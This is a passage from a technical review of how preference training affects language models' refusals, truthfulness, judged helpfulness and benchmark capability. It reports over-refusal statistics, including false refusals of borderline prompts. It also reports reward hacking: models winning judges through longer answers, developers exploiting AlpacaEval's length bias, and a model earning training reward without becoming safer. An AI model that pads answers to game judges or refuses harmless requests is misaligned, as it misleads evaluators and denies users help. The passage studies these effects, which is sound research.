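| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 39.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| XSTest, correct decisions | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.9 |

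On WildJailbreak, the Instruct model refused fewer harmful prompts after each stage, but it also refused fewer harmless ones. Its over-refusal rate fell from 11.9% to 3.6% after DPO and 2.0% after the final stage. The average of the two WildJailbreak scores barely changed (84.5, 84.5, then 83.6), so it does not reflect the substantial change in behavior.

The change was larger in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. DPO lowered its refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 83.5% to 51.5% and raised its answer rate on harmless ones from 86.9% to 99.6%. That trade may benefit an internal tool with trusted users, but it makes a public chatbot that attackers constantly probe much less safe.

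Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a lower readiness to refuse from a poorer ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses whenever a request's apparent danger exceeds some threshold, and that apparent danger follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and harmless prompts. The distance between the two curves is then

$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless refused})$$

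where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. For the 7B Instruct model on WildJailbreak, $d'$ is 2.05 after SFT, 2.40 after DPO and 2.55 at the end. On these assumptions, the model got somewhat better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart while requiring stronger signs of danger before it refused. The harmless side has only 250 prompts, so the improvement in $d'$ is uncertain. The lower readiness to refuse is much clearer.

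The table also shows mixed safety results for both branches of Olmo 3 after DPO, rather than a uniform decline. HarmBench scores improved in both branches, and the Think model refused more harmful WildJailbreak prompts, but its unsafe rate rose on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. These tests use different prompts and judges. HarmBench, for instance, includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text and uses a classifier called WildGuard to judge whether each answer is safe.

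### What the preferences rewarded

Olmo 3's preference data may partly explain this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* lists 10,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations in addition to the strong-over-weak pairs and the pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Ettinger and colleagues generated these conversations with models too. About a tenth of the prompts in the Instruct data came from safety datasets, so this stage did cover safety.

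However, the preferred answers in the strong-over-weak pairs came from Qwen3 32B, which refused only 25.7% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts with its reasoning turned off, as it was for the Instruct data. The Instruct SFT model already refused 80.9% before DPO. Many of the preferred answers to jailbreak-style prompts therefore probably complied, and DPO would have made similar answers more likely.

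The Think branch fits this explanation less well. Its preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned on, which refused only 12.6%, yet DPO raised the Think model's refusals from 23.4% to 27.5%. DPO trains on the contrast within each pair, so refusals could rise if the weaker model, which wrote the rejected answers, complied even more often. Settling this would require a version trained without the safety prompts, or one trained with only refusals as the preferred answers to harmful prompts. Ettinger and colleagues did train a version without the safety prompts while choosing their data mix, but they published only its capability scores.

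The final stage had no explicit safety reward either. Its prompts covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. For chat with a reference answer, the model judge's instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and creativity among the criteria, but not harm. A side experiment suggests that rewards with no explicit safety component can still make a model more or less safe. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained Olmo 3 model, with no SFT or DPO, using one type of task at a time. Training on general chat raised its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 55.7%. Training instead on precise instructions, such as rules about format, lowered the rate from 39.0% to 10.3%.

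Longer reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on another version. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the run for Olmo 3 Think 32B from 750 to 2,300 steps, its refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. Because $d'$ stayed at about 2, the model became much more likely to refuse but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Evidently, a reward that doesn't include safety can either raise or lower refusal rates.

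None of these stages used new human comparisons. The Olmo 3 results are good evidence that preference training can weaken the refusals a model learned in SFT, but weak evidence about how often this happens when people supply the labels, particularly if they are instructed to penalize harm.

### Human labels can favor either goal

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested that case with two sets of human comparisons. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

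Helpfulness and safety conflict because the most helpful reply can also be the least safe. If a user asks for help planning a robbery, a detailed plan is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Reward models trained mainly on comparisons for one goal did "much worse than chance" on comparisons for the other. A model that had learned nothing about the other goal would score near chance, so a score far below chance means the reward model had learned to systematically score the worse reply higher.

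Accordingly, the language models trained with RLHF on the helpfulness comparisons alone were far easier for workers to provoke into harmful responses than those trained on both sets. This comparison is little evidence about how RLHF compares with SFT, since Bai and colleagues had no SFT stage. It does isolate the effect of the preference data quite well, because the method was the same and the labels were human in both cases.

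Training on both sets mostly resolved the conflict. The reward models learned to favor help in ordinary conversations and polite refusal in harmful ones, and the exact mixture of data mattered less for larger models. Some conflict remained in the trained models. Bai and colleagues suspected that their method of collecting harmlessness data was part of the problem. Workers steered each conversation toward worse replies, so the data contained many examples of bad behavior but few very good responses to difficult requests.

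Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its safety examples, keeping the helpfulness examples fixed. As the share of safety examples rose, the average safety score improved greatly and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant. This looks like strong evidence that adding safety data doesn't reduce helpfulness.

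Meta's experiment with safety data is weaker evidence than it looks. Meta scored the answers with its own reward models, trained on its own labels, so the scores are not an independent check. Meta also presented the experiment as varying the data in its RLHF stage, but it made each version by fine-tuning the pretrained model for two passes with its SFT recipe. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding safety data, not what reinforcement learning adds to SFT.

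A second comparison addresses that question more directly because the models differed in their RLHF training. Meta again used its own reward models, this time to score two intermediate chat models, only one of which had seen adversarial prompts during RLHF. That model had higher safety scores, especially among the worst answers, and similar helpfulness scores.

Meta also counted false refusals, which rose with the share of safety data even though average helpfulness did not fall. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused a far larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. Such prompts are rare in ordinary use, so more refusals on them would barely affect an average over all prompts.

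### Safety SFT against preference training

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same pretrained or SFT model on the same safety prompts, one by imitating safe answers and the other by learning from comparisons between answers, then test both for unsafe answers and over-refusal. Meta came close to this but changed methods partway. After a few thousand safe example answers, the model was already writing more detailed safe responses than the average annotator, and Meta switched entirely to RLHF for safety.

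Recent work on repairing the safety of reasoning models does not provide a head-to-head comparison either. Researchers at Cognizant collected published results from several such repairs. STAR-1 used SFT on 1,000 curated examples and raised the average safety rate of a 7B reasoning model from 45.4% to 93.3%. STAIR combined SFT with repeated rounds of DPO and raised an 8B model's score on a jailbreak test from 0.41 to 0.88, where 1 is best. The methods cannot be ranked from these figures because the models, prompts and judges were all different. The STAR-1 result does show that SFT alone can produce a very large improvement when the starting model is unsafe.

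Reinforcement learning aimed directly at safety can also fail. The Cognizant researchers trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded the model for refusing the harmful requests and giving helpful answers to the harmless ones. The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to each prompt against one another. On 200 new harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers went from 15.4% to 15.2% (95% interval for the change: −1.9 to +1.6 points).

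The reward during training was nevertheless high. This may partly be because every training prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which the researchers removed for the test. The model could earn its reward by following that instruction without becoming safer when it was missing. Because this was one run with one set of settings, and AI supplied the reward, the result is more a reason for caution about judging a safety stage by its training reward than evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

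### Why the TruthfulQA results conflict

Truthfulness needs a separate test, because a model can refuse every harmful request and still repeat falsehoods. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, for example about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Studies of RLHF have reported both gains and losses on it:

| Study | Model sizes | Answer format | Compared with | Result |
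|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Up to 52B | Multiple choice | Models without RLHF | Up for large models, and more so with size |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 1.3B to 175B | Free text | GPT-3 | Truthful and informative about twice as often |
| Meta (Llama 2) | 7B to 70B | Free text | Pretrained models | Up by 14 to 24 points |
| Li and colleagues | 1.4B to 7B | Multiple choice | Pretrained models | Down by 25% in relative terms, mostly in SFT |

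The studies differ at least in model size, training data and question format, any of which could matter.

Answer format is the easiest explanation to test. Free-text scoring gives a model more ways to do well, since the model can hedge or correct the premise of a question. An evasive reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the free-text studies also require answers to be informative. Both free-text studies found gains, but the two multiple-choice studies had conflicting results, so format cannot fully explain the differences.

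Model size has more support as an explanation. Bai and colleagues found the gain in truthfulness only in their large models, and Li and colleagues tested nothing above 7 billion parameters. Both studies used preference data from the same Anthropic collection, which makes size a more likely reason for their different results. InstructGPT also fits this explanation, since its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size.

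Llama 2's 7B model rose from 33.3% to 57.0% on TruthfulQA after training as an assistant, a gain of about 24 points, while the 70B model gained only 14. Small models can therefore become more truthful after such training, and the gain doesn't always grow with size.

Meta's figures also allow a rough test of training data, because its researchers scored three families of 7B models in the same free-text format:

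| 7B model | Pretrained | Assistant version | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT | 29.1 | 30.0 | 0.9 |
| Falcon | 26.0 | 28.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 23.8 |

Even with size and format held fixed, the gain ranged from about 1 to 24 points. The pretrained models differed, but their starting scores were close, so most of the spread probably comes from what happened after pretraining. As with toxicity, the figures don't show how much of Llama 2's gain came from SFT and how much from RLHF.

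Most of the loss in truthfulness in Li and colleagues' study occurred during SFT, when the models imitated the preferred answer from each pair. A preferred answer can be false, just as it can be toxic. Bai and colleagues skipped SFT, so their models weren't trained to imitate those answers in the same way. This difference could explain the opposite results from similar preference data as easily as model size could.

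Data quality in SFT probably explains much of the conflict, and model size may affect what preference training adds afterwards. Checking this would take little compute. Running RLHF on one of Li and colleagues' small models without the SFT step would show whether the loss disappears, and scoring the same models in both formats would show how much the choice of test contributes to the conflict.

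## Helpfulness as people and model judges rate it

To measure helpfulness, researchers show a judge two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The judge may be a paid worker, a visitor to a website or a language model. Models usually do better on these tests after preference training. Some of the gain comes from longer and more heavily formatted answers, which people and model judges both tend to prefer. In one set of experiments, length explained from about half to nearly all of the rise in reward.

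### Win rates and Elo scores

A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. It depends on the opponent as much as on the model. Elo scores, which come from chess, put many models on one scale, so that the gap between two scores gives a predicted win rate:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points, a conversion that Bai and colleagues used to compare their reward model's scores with workers' choices. Solving the formula for the gap gives

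$$E_A - E_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{P}{1-P}$$

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against its SFT baseline means odds of 73.4 to 26.6, or 2.76. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of those odds, 0.441, by 400 gives a gap of 176 Elo points. The same increase in win rate adds more Elo points when the win rate is already high. Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 points, while going from 90% to 95% adds 130.

The Elo scale also assumes that gaps add up, which can be checked with figures from Ouyang and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. The FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT baseline, which puts it 149 points below the baseline. InstructGPT was 176 points above the baseline, so it should have beaten the FLAN version 87% of the time. It actually won 78% (±4) of direct comparisons. For T0, the same calculation predicts 88%,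 and the direct result was 79% (±4). Elo gaps inferred through a third model can be too large, so a direct comparison with the SFT baseline is better evidence.

### How the tests work

OpenAI's contractors judged InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. They compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which OpenAI chose as the baseline because it ranked near the middle. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked faults such as ignoring an instruction. The contractors had not written these prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

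Anthropic's workers wrote their own requests, chatting with two models at once and choosing the better reply at each turn. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects similar comparisons from volunteers. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes. The site then turns the votes into scores.

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use model judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most popular tests, AlpacaEval, which has 805 fixed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes a baseline answer to each one and also judges the tested model's answer against it. The judge receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

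Arena-Hard uses harder questions. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo check each for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They kept prompts with at least six of the seven and drew two from each of 250 topics. The judge model first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each of the 500 prompts twice, swapping the order of the answers, so testing a model takes 1,000 judgements and costs about $20.

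AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank models much as Chatbot Arena's voters do, with rank correlations of 0.94 across 38 models and 0.93 across 20, respectively. However, those models ranged from weak to very strong. A judge that can sort them may still be a poor measure of a single training stage, because the models before and after it share most of their knowledge and may differ mainly in style.

### Human votes for InstructGPT and Anthropic's models

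The 73.4% win rate over SFT could have reflected the tastes of the contractors who labelled the training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers. This group had produced no training data and did not take a screening test. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did and ranked the models similarly.

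A test of the reward models supports this. Ouyang and colleagues split the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. Guessing would score 50%, so the models kept nearly nine tenths of their advantage over guessing when predicting new labellers' choices. Those labellers had come through the same suppliers and followed similar instructions, so the result doesn't extend to the general public.

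Contractors also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 and made up fewer facts. On tasks where the prompt supplied all the necessary information, 21% of its answers contained invented details, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. These differences reflect SFT as well as reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues reported that helpfulness Elo scores rose substantially during RLHF, but their starting point was a context-distilled model, not an SFT baseline.

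One of their experiments avoids this problem by comparing two RLHF models. For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its models roughly weekly on workers' choices between the newest models' replies. To test whether the newer comparisons helped, Bai and colleagues trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on an equally large mixture of early and later ones. Workers clearly preferred the second model. Human labels were evidently more useful when they included comparisons of the better answers that a partly trained model could write.

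Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose conversations with high-quality assistant replies. Workers preferred the RLHF model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. This is indirect evidence that RLHF could beat SFT on such writing, because a model that imitated the writers perfectly would only match them. Bai and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for real tasks. The model was also trained on choices from the same pool of workers who judged it.

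The reward model's scores poorly predicted the Elo gains measured from workers' choices. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to a shift in the trained model's answers away from the kind of text the reward model had learned from.

### The RLHF stage of Rufus-Air

Amazon's Rufus-Air shows what RLHF can add to a much stronger model. Chang and colleagues ended their pipeline with RLHF to make the model's final answers concise, helpful and harmless. The answers had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content.

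The stage used no new human labels. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the answers that Rufus-Air generated during training. For prompts, Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets. They removed pairs with empty or otherwise broken answers, then scored the rest with the reward model:

| Dataset | Pairs before and after filtering | Mean reward, preferred and rejected | Mean tokens, preferred and rejected |
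|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 → 53,502 | 17.06, 12.08 | 1,055, 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 → 29,506 | 9.60, 2.95 | 439, 373 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 112,052 → 75,815 | −4.23, −8.41 | 79, 73 |

The reward levels are not comparable between datasets. HelpSteer3 had the widest gap between preferred and rejected answers, but during training on its prompts the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score answers to such complex requests.

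Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts also failed, and it noticeably worsened coding and instruction following. Prompts that tested precise instructions or tool use were unsuitable too, because the reward model could not detect whether an answer met every constraint. The final run used the 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts. A dataset whose stored answers differ clearly can evidently still be a bad source of prompts, because the reward model has to score new answers from a different model.

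Training used GRPO, with five answers to each of 768 prompts at every step. A linear length penalty lowered the reward of overlong answers, but only when their original reward was positive. Chang and colleagues released the checkpoint from iteration 29, by which time the model had practised on roughly 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the set. The results before and after the stage were:

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
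|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | +6.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | +14.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.75 | −1.25 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0 |

On the Elo scale, the stage helped almost as much on hard prompts (about 88 points) as on creative writing (about 102 points). The creative-writing score rose more than twice as much, but the hard-prompt score started much closer to the ceiling. The monitored benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the drop on AIME 2024 is less than one problem.

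Rufus-Air gained most of its lead on hard prompts before RLHF. It had already scored 83.1, while the official post-trained version of the same pretrained model scored 55.0. Its earlier stages trained mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use, so a model judge's helpfulness ratings can rise substantially without any reward for general preferences.

The evidence for the stage itself comes from one training run and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Chang and colleagues tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during the run, so the test was not entirely separate from training. They report no test of harmlessness, one of the stage's three aims.

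### How longer answers win

In the Rufus-Air datasets, preferred answers were longer on average than rejected ones, by 69% in Arena Human Preference, 18% in HelpSteer3 and 8% in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward length itself.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of RLHF's gain comes from this. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and conversations with machine-made preferences (RLCD). Besides ordinary PPO, they ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length $L$:

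$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward contains no information about what the answer says. As a further control, Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Model judges set up to imitate human annotators then compared each method with ordinary SFT output on 500 prompts per dataset:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
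| SFT | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| PPO with the learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% wins | 257 tokens, 58% wins | 94 tokens, 63% wins |
| PPO with the length reward | 118 tokens, 56% wins | 252 tokens, 59% wins | 98 tokens, 64% wins |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% wins | 249 tokens, 57% wins | 117 tokens, 52% wins |

The length reward did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. This is a serious problem because the learned rewards were supposed to reflect quality.

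But longer text alone doesn't explain the wins. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest SFT answers were longer than those from PPO with the length reward, yet they barely beat ordinary SFT output or did slightly worse. Removing the KL penalty from the length-reward runs made the answers longer on both datasets, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

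They also measured how much reward PPO gained at a fixed length, by sorting answers into bands of 20 tokens and comparing PPO with SFT inside each band. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is rough, because few SFT answers were as long as the PPO ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% remained.

When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack it fell from 70% to 61.9%, still above chance, so that reward model had learned more than length.

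Attempts to limit answer length during PPO had mixed results. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so almost half the text had added nothing the judges valued. On RLCD, the same change shortened answers only from 94 to 82 tokens, and they won just 41% of comparisons. Training failed completely with a direct length penalty on two of the datasets. Rufus-Air trained successfully with such a penalty, so the method does not always fail, although Rufus-Air's reward model and starting model were much stronger.

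### What length control subtracts

Benchmark designers can also correct for length after the judging. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval by fitting a regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form, it is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(q + \phi \tanh(\Delta \ell) + d_x\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length in standard deviations, and $d_x$ accounts for how hard instruction $x$ is. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less. Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by setting $\Delta\ell$ to 0 and averaging the predictions over all instructions.

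Suppose a model is exactly as good as its opponent but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.6. The length term is then 0.46 and the raw win rate is 61%. Removing the term lowers the win rate to 50%.

GPT-4 Turbo's raw AlpacaEval score was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Controlling for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, bringing the judge's ranking closer to that of human voters, even though those voters like long answers too.

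Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking after the correction for length. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. One Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the opponent's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the opponent's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and overtook it. Comparing two different models doesn't show how much either gained from its own preference training.

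Length control can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were similar in length to the opponent's and compared well with them. An early version of the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%.

Scores need to be corrected for formatting as well as length. Li, Chiang and colleagues did both for Arena-Hard, controlling for headings, bold text and lists. Without any training, asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detailed answers raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, a larger gain than Rufus-Air's on hard prompts. Under style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. Chang and colleagues report plain win rates for Rufus-Air and do not mention style control, so some of its gain could come from style despite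 the length penalty.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same correction to human votes from Chatbot Arena, measuring each length difference relative to the combined length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text had coefficients of 0.031 or less. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

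These coefficients give a rough idea of how much of InstructGPT's human-rated gain could remain after adjusting for length. If one unit of the length measure is a standard deviation, a length advantage of one standard deviation turns an even match into a 56% win rate. Removing an advantage of that size from InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over SFT leaves 68%, and removing one twice as large leaves 63%. This is only a plausibility check, because Chatbot Arena's visitors in 2024 may have reacted to length differently from OpenAI's contractors in 2022, but it suggests that length alone is unlikely to explain the whole preference for InstructGPT.

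### When style helps the reader

Controlling for answer length can remove real differences in quality. LMSYS gives the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question. The steps make the answer longer and may make it more accurate, but the regression cannot separate the two effects because nobody assigned the lengths at random. Length-controlled scores could therefore underestimate what preference training adds, while raw scores could overestimate it.

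In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the RLHF Book, Lambert argues that style is part of what RLHF is for, since a clear or entertaining presentation has value of its own. People pay for new books that retell known stories, for example. Style also includes more than length. Lambert attributes the high Chatbot Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to a personality that was more succinct and clever than other models' at the time.

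Lambert prints two explanations of RLHF from the Tülu 3 family, one from the model after SFT and one after a length-controlled form of DPO. Both contain similar information, including applications and challenges, but the DPO answer is more than 50% longer and sets these out in separate lists under bold headings. That might make it easier to skim for an overview, but it gives anyone who wants a short definition more to read.

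This defence does not cover every gain on a chat benchmark. Lambert also describes many models whose scores on AlpacaEval and similar tests rose enormously without a proportional improvement on Chatbot Arena, and some that got worse at mathematics or coding. He cites Starling Beta as a better balance. Training with a reward model and PPO made its answers longer, but the model also moved up ten places in Chatbot Arena.

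Even a real user's vote records only which answer looked better at the time, and users can prefer a confident, well-organized answer that is wrong. LMSYS planned to run randomized trials, which could vary length and formatting while keeping the content fixed. To test whether the preferred style is also useful, such a trial would have to measure what readers understood from each answer or managed to do with it, as well as which one they chose.

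## Mathematics and other capability tests

Style affects scores on tests with known answers less than it affects helpfulness ratings, and preference training has less consistent effects on these scores. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning lowered scores on several standard tasks, but a change to the training reversed most of the losses. Preference training has raised most later models' mathematics scores by a few points, though it has raised some by about ten and lowered others. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers directly, has also raised mathematics scores. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

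### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tasks. This is an example of an alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by training a model to do what people want. The losses appeared on four tests:

- SQuAD asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer.
- DROP also asks about a passage, but often requires counting or arithmetic.
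- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description.
- The translation test goes from French to English.

To repair the losses, the final InstructGPT models also trained on ordinary pretraining text during PPO, which adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

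Here $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets how much predicting it counts. The 175-billion-parameter models scored as follows with a few solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO only | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
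| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Compared with the SFT baseline, PPO alone lost 8 to 14 points on three of the tests. With pretraining text, the model beat the SFT baseline on every test except DROP. (As with toxicity, PPO started from a different SFT model, so these differences are not exactly the effect of PPO.)

SFT caused some of the alignment tax. On DROP, without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT baseline 15.8 and the final InstructGPT 15.2, so nearly all of that loss occurred before RLHF.

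Part of the loss may also come from the form of the answers. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match a short reference answer, and it penalizes extra words. If the model puts a three-word reference answer in a twelve-word sentence, F1 is only 0.4. When the prompt included solved examples, which show the model what form to use, InstructGPT's deficit to GPT-3 on DROP shrank from 12.3 points to 1.9. Form cannot explain the whole loss, because PPO alone still lowered the SQuAD score by 17.8 points when the prompt included examples.

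Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, 100 times its default. The reward fell sharply, but scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts and so does little to protect behavior on other kinds of text. Even with pretraining text mixed in, doubling the length of PPO training lowered the small model's DROP and SQuAD scores from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

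### Losses in small models and gains in large ones

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF on accuracy depended on model size. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, including HellaSwag and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. RLHF severely lowered the scores of their smaller models. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it did, even though they mixed no pretraining text into the RLHF training.

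One proposed explanation for capability losses is forgetting, since training on a narrow range of text can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. Bai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that large models forget less. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training reduced its losses on benchmarks, which is consistent with this explanation.

The gains in large models probably have a different cause. A pretrained model may fail a question given without solved examples because it does not respond to it as a question to answer. Solved examples make the task clear, and so does training as an assistant. This would explain why the gains disappeared when the prompt had examples, and why RLHF on ordinary conversations improved the programming scores of models that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on code. These results compare RLHF models with pretrained ones, and SFT should bring much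 the same benefit, so they are weak evidence for RLHF in particular.

Model size alone cannot explain why Anthropic's results differ from OpenAI's. PPO without pretraining text lowered GPT-3's SQuAD score more at 175 billion parameters (17.8 points) than at 1.3 billion (10.8). The type of test may matter more. Five of Anthropic's seven tests are multiple-choice, so a model cannot lose marks on them for a wordy answer. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which requires the model to write its answer.

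Later evidence suggests that SFT can cause more forgetting than preference training. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far each stage moved the weights of several open models. SFT stages moved them by about 15% of their norm, while DPO stages moved them by 0.1% or less. However, the size of a weight change is only a rough guide to the damage it does. A DPO update changed the models' outputs hundreds or thousands of times as much as a random update of the same size, while an SFT update changed them about five times as much.

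A recent example of severe damage from SFT comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three safety datasets and tested it on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They then repeated the training after the model had rewritten each dataset in its own words:

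| Safety dataset | MATH500 before | After SFT | After SFT on rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 81.4 | 10.2 | 65.6 |
| STAR-1 | 81.4 | 54.3 | 64.4 |
| R1-ACT | 81.4 | 20.0 | 59.0 |

The rewritten data preserved nearly all of the safety gain. Xie and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from imitating text unlike the model's own. If so, reinforcement learning should do less damage, because the model learns from answers it has just written. One of the large safety gains from SFT described earlier also came from training on STAR-1, so such gains can come with a large loss in mathematical ability.

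### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Lambert and colleagues published scores after each stage of Tülu 3's training, so readers can separate the effects of preference training from those of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The scores include GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and HumanEval+, a programming test.

| Test | 8B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | 70B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
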